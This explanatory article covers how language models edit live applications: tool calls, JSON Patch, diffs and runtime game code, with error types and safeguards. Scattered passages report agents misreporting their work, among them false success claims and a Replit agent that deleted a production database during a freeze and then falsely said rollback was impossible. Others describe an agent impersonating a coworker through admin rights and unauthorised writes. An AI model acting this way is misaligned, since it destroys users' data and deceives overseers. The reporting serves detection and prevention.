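# Wrong changes and false reports by language models in running applications: how to detect, undo and measure them

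## How a language model changes a running application, and how it goes wrong

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now operate other software. Companies connect them to shops, calendars, databases and games, and the models change those applications while people are using them. The models sometimes make wrong changes or misreport what they changed, and either failure can occur without the other.

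Application state is the data that determines what a running application shows and does at a given moment. In an online shop, it includes every order, with its items, prices and delivery address. For example, order 1043 contains 2 mugs at $12 each, 1 lamp at $40 and 1 poster at $8, for a total of $72, and is due to go to the customer's home. The customer types "take the lamp off and send it to my office" in the shop's chat window, where "it" means the order. The correct result is an order with no lamp, a total of $32 and the office address already saved in the customer's account, with nothing else in the shop changed.

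### State and the loop

A model cannot change the order directly. It produces text, and other software acts on that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer gives the model a list of operations and the inputs each one takes. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, and the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model answers without making another request. An agent is a language model running in such a loop, where it reads information, takes actions through software and sees the results. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models.

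For order 1043 the loop might run like this:

1. The model calls `get_order(1043)` and `get_addresses()` and reads the items, the total and the stored addresses.
2. It proposes two changes, `remove_item(1043, "lamp")` and `set_address(1043, "office")`.
3. The shop's software carries them out, and the changes commit, meaning that they become durable or visible to others, such as the payment system and the warehouse.
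4. The software returns a result for each call.
5. The model tells the customer that the lamp is off, the total is $32 and the order will go to the office.

There is a gap between steps 3 and 4. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark that runs agents against copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar, describe an application's interface as a function:

*f* : (*r*, *S*) → (*S′*, *O*)

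A request *r*, applied to the state *S*, produces a new state *S′* and an output *O*. The agent observes *r* and *O* but never observes *S′* directly. If the shop returns only "ok" for the removal, the model has no evidence about the new total unless it reads the order again. If it doesn't, anything it says about the total is a guess, even if it happens to be right.

Pysklo and colleagues also treat state as a set of tables in which every operation inserts, updates or deletes a record. A program can then produce a state diff, which lists the differences between the tables before and after a change. The correct diff for order 1043 has three entries: the lamp's line is deleted, the total changes from 72 to 32, and the address changes to the office.

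### Four routes from the model to the state

The functions in the loop above are tool calls in the narrow sense. The shop's developers wrote `remove_item` for this purpose, and it can recalculate the total without the model.

A patch to structured data bypasses such functions. The model receives the order as a document and returns a list of edits to it. In JSON Patch, a standard notation for such edits, removing the second line is written `{"op": "remove", "path": "/lines/1"}`, because counting starts at zero. The model has to add one operation for the total and another for the address. Bai and Cai (2026) built a system of this type in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*. SQL statements that a model sends straight to a database also change the data without running any rule that exists only in the application's code.

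The model can also write code that the application loads while it is running. *RAVEN* (2025) lets blind and low-vision people alter a 3D scene by asking. The model writes code for the game engine Unity, and a component named GROMIT compiles it and attaches it to an object in the live scene. In the shop, the model could similarly write a short script that searches the order for lamps and deletes them. Such a script can do anything the program around it permits.

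A language model can operate an application by clicking and typing, without any special support from the application. The model receives a screenshot and responds with an action, such as pressing the cross beside the lamp, opening the address menu or choosing the office.

The routes overlap because Anthropic offers desktop and browser control as tools, so a click also reaches the software as a tool call. They differ in how much a program can learn about the change before it happens. The call `remove_item(1043, "lamp")` identifies the order and the item, but a click gives only screen coordinates, so a checking program has to work out from the page what is under the pointer.

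### Where the errors enter

A wrong edit is a change to application state that differs from what the user asked for or breaks the application's rules. The table uses order 1043 to show the main ways the loop can fail.

| Error | Where it enters | Outcome for order 1043 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented item or function | Proposal | The model calls `move_to_office(1043)`, which does not exist. The order keeps its lamp, its $72 total and the home address. |
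| Wrong target | Reading or proposal | The lamp disappears from order 1034, an earlier order by the same customer. |
| Wrong value | Proposal | The lamp is off and the total is $32, but the address is a plausible street that the model made up. |
| Missed dependent change | Proposal | The lamp is off and the total is still $72. |
| Collateral change | Proposal | The order is right, but the office is now the default address for every later order. |
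| Repeated effect | Application of the change | "Remove line 2" runs twice. The lamp goes, the poster moves up to line 2 and goes too, and the total is $24. |
| Misreport | Report | The address change failed. The model tells the customer that the order is going to the office. |

Inventions are usually the least dangerous of these, because most of them fail at once. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) distinguishes clicking a button that does not exist from navigating to the wrong page, which runs without an error. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found that 9,595 of 120,801 calls relied on something the environment did not contain or accept, mostly missing files and missing Python modules or names. Such calls appeared in 43.9% of the runs, but the sample leaned heavily towards failed runs. Among the runs that solved their task, the share was 32.3%.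 The usual effect was a delay, with a median of three further steps where the agent recovered.

Invented parameters are worse than invented functions because a text field accepts almost anything, including a made-up address such as "123 Office Street". The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) separates the two as errors in calling a tool and errors in selecting one. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) reports a small probe in which models had to write SQL that followed rules missing from the database's schema. In several cases, the statements contained placeholders without any warning and would have silently corrupted the data.

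A model often picks the wrong record because of what it read rather than what it then decided. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. When the search showed one reservation and a count of two, 23 of 36 earlier models acted in more than half of their runs. When it listed both, only 6 did. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two from the GPT-6 family, opened the second record whenever they saw a count and then never acted. But they acted in 93 to 100% of runs when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, so a better model does not fix a lookup that hides the second match. Zhao and colleagues also added a customer with the same name and zip code as another to a retail benchmark. When the lookup returned the added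 customer first, earlier agents wrote to the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

The reading step is harder still when the agent works by clicking and typing. *HalluClear* (2026) lists the ways agents misread a screenshot: they mistake the state of the whole screen, see an element that is not there, misjudge what an element does, or confuse how elements relate. An agent that makes the last of these mistakes presses the cross beside the poster.

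Pieces of state are connected, so a model can make one change and miss others that depend on it. When a participant in the *RAVEN* study asked for a torch to be put out, the light went off but the sound of the fire continued. In games, a link between a script and an object can also be missing. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an object that renders correctly but never receives input. Bai and Cai trace part of the problem to a common way of working around the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Developers show the model only the state that the current step needs, so it may not see what else depends on that state. For example, a model that sees the item lines of order 1043 but not the total may change the lines without updating the total. Checking the patch against the full state can catch this error, but Bai and Cai concede that a wrong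 value still gets through if it is permitted and well-formed.

A collateral change is a change to something the request did not concern. When another *RAVEN* participant asked the system to "make the room white", every object in the room turned white. Collateral changes in office work can be less obvious. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, in which an agent answering a customer's email might, for example, also comment on a linked internal ticket. Across all models, 15.2% of runs included a write that the user had not authorised, which could be a write to the wrong target as well as an extra one. The rate for single models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, but this includes ambiguous requests, for which the agent should have asked a question and the goal counted as met automatically.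 Without those requests, the share was 4.1%, or about one run in 25. This last figure is the most relevant to order 1043, because it covers cases where the customer gets what they asked for but something else changes as well.

A change can take effect more than once even when every proposal was correct. For example, the software sends a request to remove the lamp, the connection drops before the answer arrives, and the software sends the request again. The repeat does no harm if the request names "the lamp", which is already gone, but if it names "line 2", it removes the poster that is now on that line. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an ordinary program retries with an identical request, which the receiving service can recognise. An agent's model writes the request afresh, possibly in different words, so the service may not recognise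 it. The paper also cites work showing that an agent restarted from a saved checkpoint can repeat actions that had already gone through, including payments.

A misreport is a statement by the model about its actions or the application's state that the records contradict or do not support. A false success is a misreport that a task is done when the state shows that it is not. In an example from Pysklo and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to organise files into a hub in the storage service Box. It tried the interface of a different feature, got empty responses and declared the task complete. Given the right documentation, the same model completed the task correctly. Models can also misreport facts. In an example from *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an agent's lookup of a hotel's address timed out, but the agent said it had found all the addresses and supplied one for the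 hotel.

### False sentences and false writes

The false hotel address doesn't change where the hotel is, and someone can look it up, find that it is wrong and ignore it. But later steps build on a false write. If order 1043 keeps its $72 total, the payment system charges $72 and the accounts record $72, because nothing marks the total as wrong.

An incident from July 2025 involved both a wrong change and a false report. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), the founder of the software community SaaStr reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted his application's production database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent then told him that a rollback to the data's earlier state was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. Trying the rollback was enough to disprove the agent's claim,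 whereas undoing the deletion required a working recovery system. A user who believed the claim would have stopped trying to recover the data.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with the task unfinished and the account still renamed.

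In the 95 failed runs studied, the error entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and in 74 runs later steps reused the wrong information. In 68 runs the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those 68. A language model annotated the runs. Almost none of them touched a shared system, so the numbers describe false beliefs within a run more than false records in an application. There is little reason to expect a false record to spread less, since other programs and people also read it.

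An agent can also make a wrong change while attempting a repair. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents that are falsely accused of mistakes after doing their work correctly. In one scenario, an agent that gives in changes a software version back to an older release, and later builds run on that release.

### The order of the work

Anyone building or judging such a system can trace a change step by step, starting with the form of the edit, because that determines which errors are possible. For example, a `remove_item` function that recalculates the total prevents the leftover $72 total.

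The next check runs before the commit. It tests whether order 1043 contains a lamp and whether the proposed state would satisfy all invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every valid state, such as "the total equals the sum of the lines". After the commit, another check compares the state diff with the postconditions, which are conditions that must hold after this particular change. Here, the order must have no lamp, a total of $32 and the office as its delivery address. The model's message to the customer then needs to be checked against the same records.

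How a change can be undone depends on whether it has had effects outside the shop. If it hasn't, the software can roll the order back to a snapshot, a saved copy of its state. Once the shop has charged the customer's card, it can only compensate, which means offsetting the charge with a new action such as a refund. The refund request should include an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service issue the refund only once even if the request arrives several times.

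Finally, to measure performance, the builder runs many requests like this customer's. A program called an oracle checks the actual state, not the model's message, to determine whether each order is correct.

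## Choosing the form in which the model expresses a change

The shop's software can accept the change to order 1043 in at least four forms. The model can rewrite the whole order with the corrections included. It can write a text diff, which lists the lines to delete and add. It can write a structured patch, in which each operation gives the path to a field. Or it can state only its intent (which object, which field, which value) and leave the editing to ordinary code.

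Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes an old version *C* and a new version *C′* and produces an edit. Patch takes the old version and the edit and must give back the new version:

Patch(*C*, Diff(*C*, *C′*)) = *C′*

When the model rewrites the whole document, the edit is *C′* itself, so Patch has nothing to compute. In the other three forms, the model writes something shorter, and a program has to find the part of the document it refers to. The result can then be wrong because the model wrote a wrong edit or because the program put a correct edit in the wrong place.

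| Form | What the model has to get right | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Every line, including those that should stay the same | Often not at all. A missing poster looks like an intended deletion. |
| Text diff | The old text, the new text and the place | The tool rejects the diff or applies it in the wrong place. |
| Structured patch | The path, the value and every dependent field | A path that does not exist fails. A path to the wrong item works. |
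| Stated intent | The object, the field and the value | The code refuses an unknown target. A wrong but existing target goes through. |

### A comparison on configuration files

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested three of these forms on configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers. The files set values such as how many copies of a service run and how much memory each copy gets. They are written in YAML, a text format in which indentation shows what belongs to what. Each of the 83 tasks was to change one value. Davineni ran every task with five random seeds on a small model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 415 runs per form and model. A program then compared the files before and after each run and counted the run as correct if the target field had its new value and no other field had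 changed.

| Form | Correct, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Correct, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Text diff, applied strictly | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Text diff, applied strictly, with up to two retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Stated intent, applied by code | 100% | 100% |

Flash rearranged the whole file, and its rewrites differed from the original by 921 lines on average. Sonnet 5 got 405 of 415 rewrites right. Its 10 failures were spread over 6 tasks, each of which it got right with some seeds and wrong with others. A developer who ran every task once would have seen two failures on average and assumed the other unstable tasks were solved. In five of the six tasks, some runs dropped the field that the model was supposed to change. Such losses can accumulate over a long session of edits.

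Rewriting also takes more output, because the model has to produce the whole file, about 9,300 tokens (word fragments), to change one number. Stating an intent takes 50 to 150 tokens. In an early run, Davineni limited the output to 4,000 tokens, which cut the files off partway and made Sonnet 5 appear to be right only 2.4% of the time.

A text diff gives a line number and the old text, and a strict tool rejects it if they don't match the file. Text diffs scored low, but most of the rejected ones had the right content and the wrong line numbers. Davineni therefore collected 415 new diffs from Sonnet 5 and applied the same set with increasingly tolerant tools.

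| Tool | Applied | Correct | Applied wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Ignores line numbers, requires a unique match | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0% |
| GNU patch, allowing inexact matches | 96.4% | 82.4% | 14.0% |
| GNU patch, also ignoring whitespace | 96.4% | 76.1% | 20.2% |

All the percentages are shares of the 415 diffs. Of the diffs that GNU patch, a standard tool, applied, about one in seven produced a wrong result without an error, or one in five when it ignored whitespace. This silent misapplication happened because the file describes many services with similar settings, and the models tended to write only the changed line, without the lines around it. A diff that raises `cpu: 100m` to `cpu: 200m` therefore fits several services. Davineni checked 30 outputs by hand, including 10 misapplied diffs, and agreed with the checking program on all of them.

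For changes that nobody reviews, the tool that required a unique match is better than GNU patch, even though it produced fewer correct files (67.5% compared with 82.4%). It returned errors for the remaining third of the diffs, and software can respond to an error by asking the model again or by stopping. GNU patch produced wrong files for 14% of the diffs without reporting an error.

For the stated intent, the input to the code names the resource, the path to the field and the new value. The code finds the positions *s* and *e* where the old value starts and ends, and puts the new text together from three pieces:

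new text = text before *s* + new value + text from *e* onwards

The code can change only the old value, so the 100% follows from the method. It never called a model in these runs, because Davineni supplied the correct intent. For the other forms, the model was also given the right change, described in words. The study shows that ordinary code carries out a known change more reliably than a model does. It did not measure how often a model would name the wrong service, and leaves that check to human reviewers.

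About 80 of the 83 tasks edit the same file, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, and Davineni wants to confirm the 6 unstable tasks on files from many more projects. Each task changes a single existing value, and none adds or removes a block. Ordinary code can also fail silently. In another test with deliberately bad targets, the code correctly rejected missing and ambiguous ones. But when the target was an alias, which lets one YAML field reuse a value defined elsewhere, the code edited the original definition instead of rejecting the target.

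### Finding the right place in a text

Wrong line numbers were already a problem for the smaller models that Cheng and colleagues trained. They taught the same model to write edits in different formats and tested it on four sets of Python tasks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder succeeded in 57.1% of cases on average when it rewrote all the code, but in 14.1 to 37.7% when it wrote diffs that located changes by line number. The best of these diff formats included three unchanged lines around each change and had line numbers printed beside the input, so the model didn't have to count lines.

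Diffs that located the change by quoting the old text did better, reaching 45.7% with the shortest quotation that was unique in the file and 54.4% with at least three lines of context. Replacing a whole function at a time reached 57.3%, level with a full rewrite. Cheng and colleagues suggest that scattered fragments are harder for models to write because models have learned from complete code.

The two kinds of diff also failed differently. For line-numbered diffs, the tool in this experiment located the lines by number without comparing the old text. Almost all of these diffs applied, and the damage showed only when a code checker examined the result. Diffs that quoted the old text failed visibly when that text occurred more than once. The models tested are small and now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models. The weakness seems to persist, though, given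 what Sonnet 5 did with the Kubernetes files.

Line numbers can work if the model also has to quote existing text. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a system in which every patch gives a file, a line number and at least one line to delete. To insert text, the model deletes an existing line and adds it back together with the new text. In the Microsoft team's preliminary experiments, this requirement reduced off-by-one errors in line numbers. A program can also compare the quoted line with the file.

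An edit that identifies its target by quoted text alone can change the wrong passage. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 edits known to be correct into search-and-replace instructions. Eleven of them produced the wrong document because the search text occurred more than once and the tool changed the first match. No model wrote these instructions, so the format and the tool were entirely responsible. A tool that rejects edits with several matches would have reported an error in all eleven cases. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) classifies ambiguous matches as recoverable failures of text replacement, along with search text that the tool cannot find because the spacing differs. Edits that refer to a function or class by name fail mostly when no such name exists.

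A reference that was correct when the model read the file can also be wrong by the time the edit arrives. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gave models review comments on large files in the programming language R. Most models edited far less accurately when the comments pointed five lines away from the right place. The paper recommends checking that each quoted line is still in the place the comment gives. The file-editing tool in the *hashline edit* documentation does this by labelling each line with a short code, such as `42#VK`. The two letters depend on the line's content, and the tool rejects an edit if they no longer match. With 16 possible letters there are 256 two-letter codes, so a changed line would keep its old code by chance about once in 256 times.

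### Order 1043 as a JSON Patch

An order in a shop has named fields, so an edit can refer to those instead of to lines of text. Suppose the shop stores order 1043 like this:

```json
{
  "lines": [
    {"item": "mug", "quantity": 2, "price": 12},
    {"item": "lamp", "quantity": 1, "price": 40},
    {"item": "poster", "quantity": 1, "price": 8}
  ],
  "total": 72,
  "address": "home"
}
```

Bryan and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch*, define six operations on such a document: add, remove, replace, move, copy and test. A program applies them in order, each to the result of the one before. The customer's request becomes:

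```json
[
  {"op": "remove", "path": "/lines/1"},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/total", "value": 32},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/address", "value": "office"}
]
```

Here `/lines/1` is the lamp. Suppose the customer deletes the mugs in another tab after the model has read the order. The lamp moves up to position 0 and the poster to position 1. Every operation in the patch still succeeds, but the patch removes the poster and sets the total to $32, so the customer keeps a $40 lamp they didn't want, at the wrong price.

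A "test" operation prevents this. It compares a value in the document with a stated value and fails if they differ:

```json
{"op": "test", "path": "/lines/1/item", "value": "lamp"}
```

With this line at the front, the patch fails because the order contains "poster" where the line requires "lamp", and the order stays as the customer left it. The model can then read the order again and write a new patch, which removes `/lines/0` and sets the total to $8.

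One test may not be enough. If the customer instead raises the number of mugs from two to three, the lamp is still at position 1 and the test passes. The patch then sets the total to $32, although three mugs and a poster cost $44. A second test that the total is still $72 would catch this, because the third mug has raised it to $84. The example request in the standard also includes an `If-Match` header, which lets a server refuse a patch if the document has changed since the model read it. This check covers every field, so it also rejects the patch when somebody has only changed something harmless, such as a gift note.

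The tests don't protect against a wrong choice, because a model that has mistaken the poster for the lamp will write a test for a poster, and that test will pass. It is safer for the software to add the tests itself, from the version of the order it showed the model, because the model then can't leave them out or make them up.

Stable identifiers avoid the problem of shifting positions. If the shop stores the lines under fixed keys, such as `b7` for the lamp, the model can write `{"op": "remove", "path": "/lines/b7"}` to remove the lamp wherever it is in the list. Repeating the patch fails harmlessly, because the standard requires the target of a removal to exist. *JSON Whisperer* (2025) introduces such keys for lists because models were poor at tracking how positions shift from one operation to the next. Davineni's code also looks up list entries by name.

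The standard's "add" operation creates a field if it doesn't exist yet, so a model that adds "office" under the misspelt path `/adress` gets no error, and the parcel goes to the customer's home. "Replace" fails on a missing field, so it is the better choice for existing data. The standard also requires that a failed patch change nothing. Bryan and Nottingham derive this rule from the PATCH method of HTTP, the web's protocol, which applies either the whole patch or none of it. Software that applies patches without this method should work on a copy of the order, because otherwise a failure at the third operation can leave the first two in place.

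### Changes that require further changes

A patch that removes the lamp and leaves the total at $72 is well-formed, and all its tests pass. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) measures how often models find the further changes that a request requires. Its benchmark has 150 cases, 30 for tuning the prompts and 120 for the results. In each case, a user and a model have used a conversation to build up a document such as an invoice, a shopping cart or a travel plan, with about 10, 50 or 100 values. The user then asks for one change, and the model has to answer with a JSON Patch that makes that change, all the changes that follow from it, and no others.

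Some of the connections exist only in the conversation. In one case, the user plans a trip starting on 14 May and asks for a flight two days after the start. The document records only the flight's date, 16 May. When the user moves the start to 17 May, the flight has to move to 19 May, but a model given only the document cannot infer that the flight date depends on the start date. The largest Qwen3.5 model in the test got 81.7% of the cases exactly right when given only the document, and 90.3% when also given the conversation. Six small and mid-sized models given both got between 68.3% and 93.0% exactly right.

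Kikuta divides the errors into missed edits (fields that should have changed but didn't), unnecessary edits and wrong values. Missed edits were the majority for most methods in the study. *JSON Whisperer* also names missed related updates as a main difficulty when models write patches. Checking only for changes outside the request will therefore overlook most of these errors.

Kikuta also tried combining five attempts at the same patch. Keeping only the changes on which all five agreed made the results worse for every model, because a single attempt that missed a change blocked it. Accepting every change from any attempt added many unnecessary edits. Letting the model choose one of four complete patches improved results most consistently, raising the share of exact results by 3.3 to 12.5%.

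Some of the test conditions favoured the models. The prompt included instructions to follow every dependency to its end and a warning that positions shift after a removal, and every case had a single correct answer. A language model wrote the conversations, and one person checked all the solutions. Errors could be more common in an application with a vaguer prompt, and less common with the strongest current models, which Kikuta didn't test.

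The shop can make some of these changes in code instead of relying on the model. If code calculates the total, a patch should not be able to write to it. Bai and Cai, whose system checks each patch against the whole state, also tell the model which paths it may write to. But the application has no rules for some connections. If the customer asked earlier for a note reading "the lamp is a present for Ana", removing the lamp should probably remove the note too. Kikuta suggests showing users all the further changes for approval before applying them, but hasn't tested how well that works.

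### What a narrow form leaves out

An intermediate representation, a compact description that stands between the user's request and the finished product, extends the idea of stated intent to changes with several steps. *NL2Dashboard* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for dashboards, which are pages of charts, tables and key figures. A configuration file records the title, the template and the position of each element. The model translates a request into a list of four kinds of action (change, swap, delete and add). For example, "Swap the two charts and add a table" becomes one swap and one addition. Ordinary code then updates the file and rebuilds the page from it.

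Shi and colleagues tested seven edits on each of ten dashboards. Their system completed all 70. Doubao, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had to produce a new version of the page without this representation, and they trailed the system by 35 to 62%. Of these three assistants' errors, 41% were spatial, such as a failed swap or a chart in the wrong position. In 21%, the assistant left out part of the task, and in 18% it deleted too much, sometimes the whole page. Another 12% came from misunderstanding the request, for example adding a chart instead of replacing one. In the remaining 8%, the edit had no useful effect, and in some of these cases the assistant falsely claimed that the work was done.

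Code can easily swap two entries in a configuration file, so the format plausibly prevents most of the spatial errors. But the comparison favors the format, because Shi and colleagues chose both the four actions and the seven edits, and all seven could be expressed in the four actions. They also ran their system on a different model from those behind the three assistants. *BPMN Assistant* (2025) made a closer comparison by testing the same models with both forms on business process diagrams. All of them edited more successfully through small functions than by changing the diagram's XML directly. The form made little difference when the models created diagrams from scratch. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 0.73 with the structured form and 0.70 with XML.

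The drawback of a narrow form is that users can ask for things it cannot express. The four dashboard actions, for example, offer no obvious way to make one chart twice as wide. In the shop, a customer may want the mugs sent to the office and the poster sent home, which `remove_item` and `set_address` cannot do. A model that rewrites the whole order could add a second address, but the warehouse software could not process that field. The narrow form only exposes a limit the application already has, and the model should tell the customer that the shop cannot split an order. The form itself is the obstacle when the application could do what the customer wants but the developer hasn't provided an operation for it. Developers can record refused requests and add operations for the frequent ones. For open-ended requests, such as new behaviour in a game, a small restricted language gives users more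 room than a fixed list of operations.

A strict form can also reject correct edits. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add invented fields when they call the editing tool in the coding agent Pi. The edit itself is usually correct, but Pi rejects the call and prompts the model to retry. Older Claude models didn't add such fields. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models on the editing tool in its own product, Claude Code. Willison (2026) asks whether programs like Pi should offer several editing tools and use whichever suits the model.

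JSON Patch requires software to ignore unknown fields in an operation. This is harmless if the model adds a comment. But if a customer wants to remove one of two mugs from an order and the model invents a field `"quantity": 1` for the removal, software that ignores the field removes both. For changes to orders, rejecting a call with an unknown field and asking the model again is worth the delay.

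A shop can combine forms by providing functions for items and addresses, allowing patches to a few harmless fields, and letting the model rewrite a short gift message in full. The developer should decide which form applies where. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the shorter of two formats for each edit, it chose correctly only 56.5% of the time, while a small model they had trained for this choice was right 91% of the time.

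## Loading model-written code into a running program

The edits described so far change only an application's data. A model can also change an application's behaviour by writing code that the application compiles and loads while someone is using it. Games are a good place to try this because players often want things the developers didn't foresee.

Suppose a game contains guards, villagers and a torch, and the player says, "Make the guards afraid of fire." The game has no function for fear, but a model can write a script that makes every guard within five metres of a lit torch run away from it. If the script is wrong, it may crash the game, or it may run without any error and frighten the villagers too.

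### GROMIT and LLMR

GROMIT, the component that compiles the model's code in *RAVEN*, began as a research system of its own. Nicholas Jennings and colleagues built it for Unity in 2024. As *Opportunities and Challenges for Runtime Behavior Generation in Games* describes it, a player's action sets off the whole process. For the guards, it would go like this:

1. GROMIT collects a description of the scene, including the guards and the torch.
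2. It sends the description and the request to a language model, which writes a piece of code in C#, the language of Unity scripts.
3. It compiles the code while the game is running, and compiles again if there are errors.
4. The new behaviour starts. No developer has seen the code.

Jennings and colleagues tried GROMIT in three small games. In a sandbox, players changed the scene with explicit commands. In an escape room, they used objects on each other and GROMIT generated the result. In an adventure game, they combined spells into new ones. GROMIT succeeded in up to 85% of cases where the game's systems suited it.

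Kim (2024), in a review of the GROMIT paper *What's the Game, then?*, gives second-hand figures for the separate conditions. With GPT-4 as the model, GROMIT succeeded 85% of the time in a scene called Blockland and 30% in one called Traffic. The system was the same, so the gap probably comes from how the two scenes were built, which a developer can influence. The escape room test covered 105 pairs of objects, the number that 15 objects can form, and few developers would write that many interactions by hand. For the spells, Kim reports 156 that worked and an average wait of 5.6 seconds, but not the number attempted, so the success rate can't be calculated.

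In 5.6 seconds the torch may burn out or a guard may die, leaving the script out of date. Just before loading the script, the game should therefore check that the objects it refers to still exist.

Jennings and colleagues interviewed 13 game developers, who were interested in the system but worried about quality, their player communities' expectations, and how it would fit into their work. The last worry is understandable, because a studio can't test a script before release if the model writes it only when a player asks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out that the interviews and demonstrations don't show how players fare with such a system.

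An earlier system relied more on checking code before running it. De La Torre, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMR*, divided the work among several language models with different instructions. A Planner splits the request into steps. For each step, a Scene Analyzer summarises the relevant objects, a Builder writes the code and an Inspector compares the code with a list of rules. Once the Inspector accepts the code, a compiler runs it in the live scene:

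Ω*ₙ₊₁* = *R*(*xₙ₊₁*, Ω*ₙ*)

Here Ω*ₙ* is the scene after *n* steps, *xₙ₊₁* is the next piece of code, and *R* compiles and runs it. The Builder then works from a summary of the actual scene instead of inferring what its earlier code did. But if the fourth of five steps fails, the first three have already changed the scene.

De La Torre and colleagues tested LLMR on two sets of 150 prompts. It took around a minute to complete a task. GPT-4 without the other modules made more than three times as many code errors as LLMR, both in an empty scene and in an existing one. These errors are failures to compile or run, so counting them doesn't measure whether a scene matched the request. To assess that, the researchers asked 11 people to use the system. The participants liked it, but the researchers consider it unsuitable where users need precise control.

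### Invented references and malformed code

Repairing code before loading it hides the errors in a model's first draft. In *Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes*, Liu and Tatar (2026) therefore allowed no repairs and counted every compiler error. They asked four open-weight models with 7 to 30 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Codestral and Qwen3-Coder) to build small Unity games for 26 concepts, each with one goal, such as stealth, rescue or capture. The models wrote 10,400 scripts, none of which produced a runnable scene.

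In one condition, though, 76.5% of the scripts compiled but lacked an entry point, the place where Unity starts building the scene. For example, a model might write a correct component for detecting contact between objects but no code that puts objects in the scene. Liu and Tatar attribute this to a prompt that didn't specify the task clearly enough.

The compiler errors fall into two groups. Grounding errors refer to things that don't exist in Unity or the project, or misuse things that do. In one script for the stealth game, the model attached a component called `GuardAI` to a guard, but neither the script nor the project defined it. That script produced 31 grounding errors. Hygiene errors are defects in the code itself that a programmer could spot without knowing Unity, such as a missing semicolon.

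Grounding errors made up 16% of the 90,673 errors. But this figure mostly reflects Codestral, which produced 76% of all errors, often because it switched from code to formatted text that the compiler rejected line by line. When Qwen3-Coder, the largest model, wrote scripts for Unity's editor, at least 74% of its errors were references to missing types or members. The grouping is also a little rough, since an undeclared variable counts as a hygiene error even when the model invented the name.

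The invented names usually make sense. The models wrote `AlarmSystem` for stealth and `HealthSystem` for survival, names a human programmer might well have used. Liu and Tatar didn't give the models any information about what the project contained. GROMIT and LLMR both describe the scene to the model, which should prevent some of these errors. If the description lists the guards but not their components, the model could still invent component names.

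Qwen3-Coder also wrote scripts that build the scene while the game is running, as a live application requires, instead of beforehand in the editor. When the model received only the concept description, 67.5% of the runtime scripts had compiler errors, compared with 23.5% of the editor scripts, and 19.0% compiled but had no entry point, compared with 76.5%. When it first had to write a structured plan, a format check rejected over 90% of the runtime scripts before compilation. Grounding errors almost disappeared for most concepts, partly because so few scripts reached the compiler. For a game about collecting objects, hygiene errors rose from 0.85 to 28.61 per attempt.

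An earlier study, *Grounding Machine Creativity in Game Design Knowledge Representations* (Liu and Tatar, 2026), also found no successes in 4,160 attempts with two of the models. Such models can do better than these two results. *Mage* (Liu and Tatar, 2026) used the same 26 concepts with a prompt that names the class that must build the scene and warns of six common Unity mistakes. With this prompt, 83% of Qwen3-Coder's scripts compiled and 80% ran. Other settings also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole improvement.

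But most of these running scenes were nearly empty. Some had a start function that did nothing, and others contained a single object. None used the tags that identify objects in the reference game, such as "Player". The tag comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models hadn't seen the reference game and a good game with different tags would fail it too. When Liu and Tatar gave the models a detailed description of the finished game's behaviour, the code followed its rules closely. But the scripts were longer and had more places to fail, and on average only 14% of them ran, compared with 43% without the description.

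A developer who picks a model or prompt by how often its code compiles may therefore end up with scripts that do very little. *Mage* tested only models that fit on a single graphics card. Frontier models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but an empty script from one would still compile.

### A ladder of checks

Software can run a series of checks on the model's code before loading it into the live game. Each check in the table catches an error that the previous check misses.

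| Check | Error it catches | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the text | A missing closing bracket | A reference to `GuardAI`, which doesn't exist |
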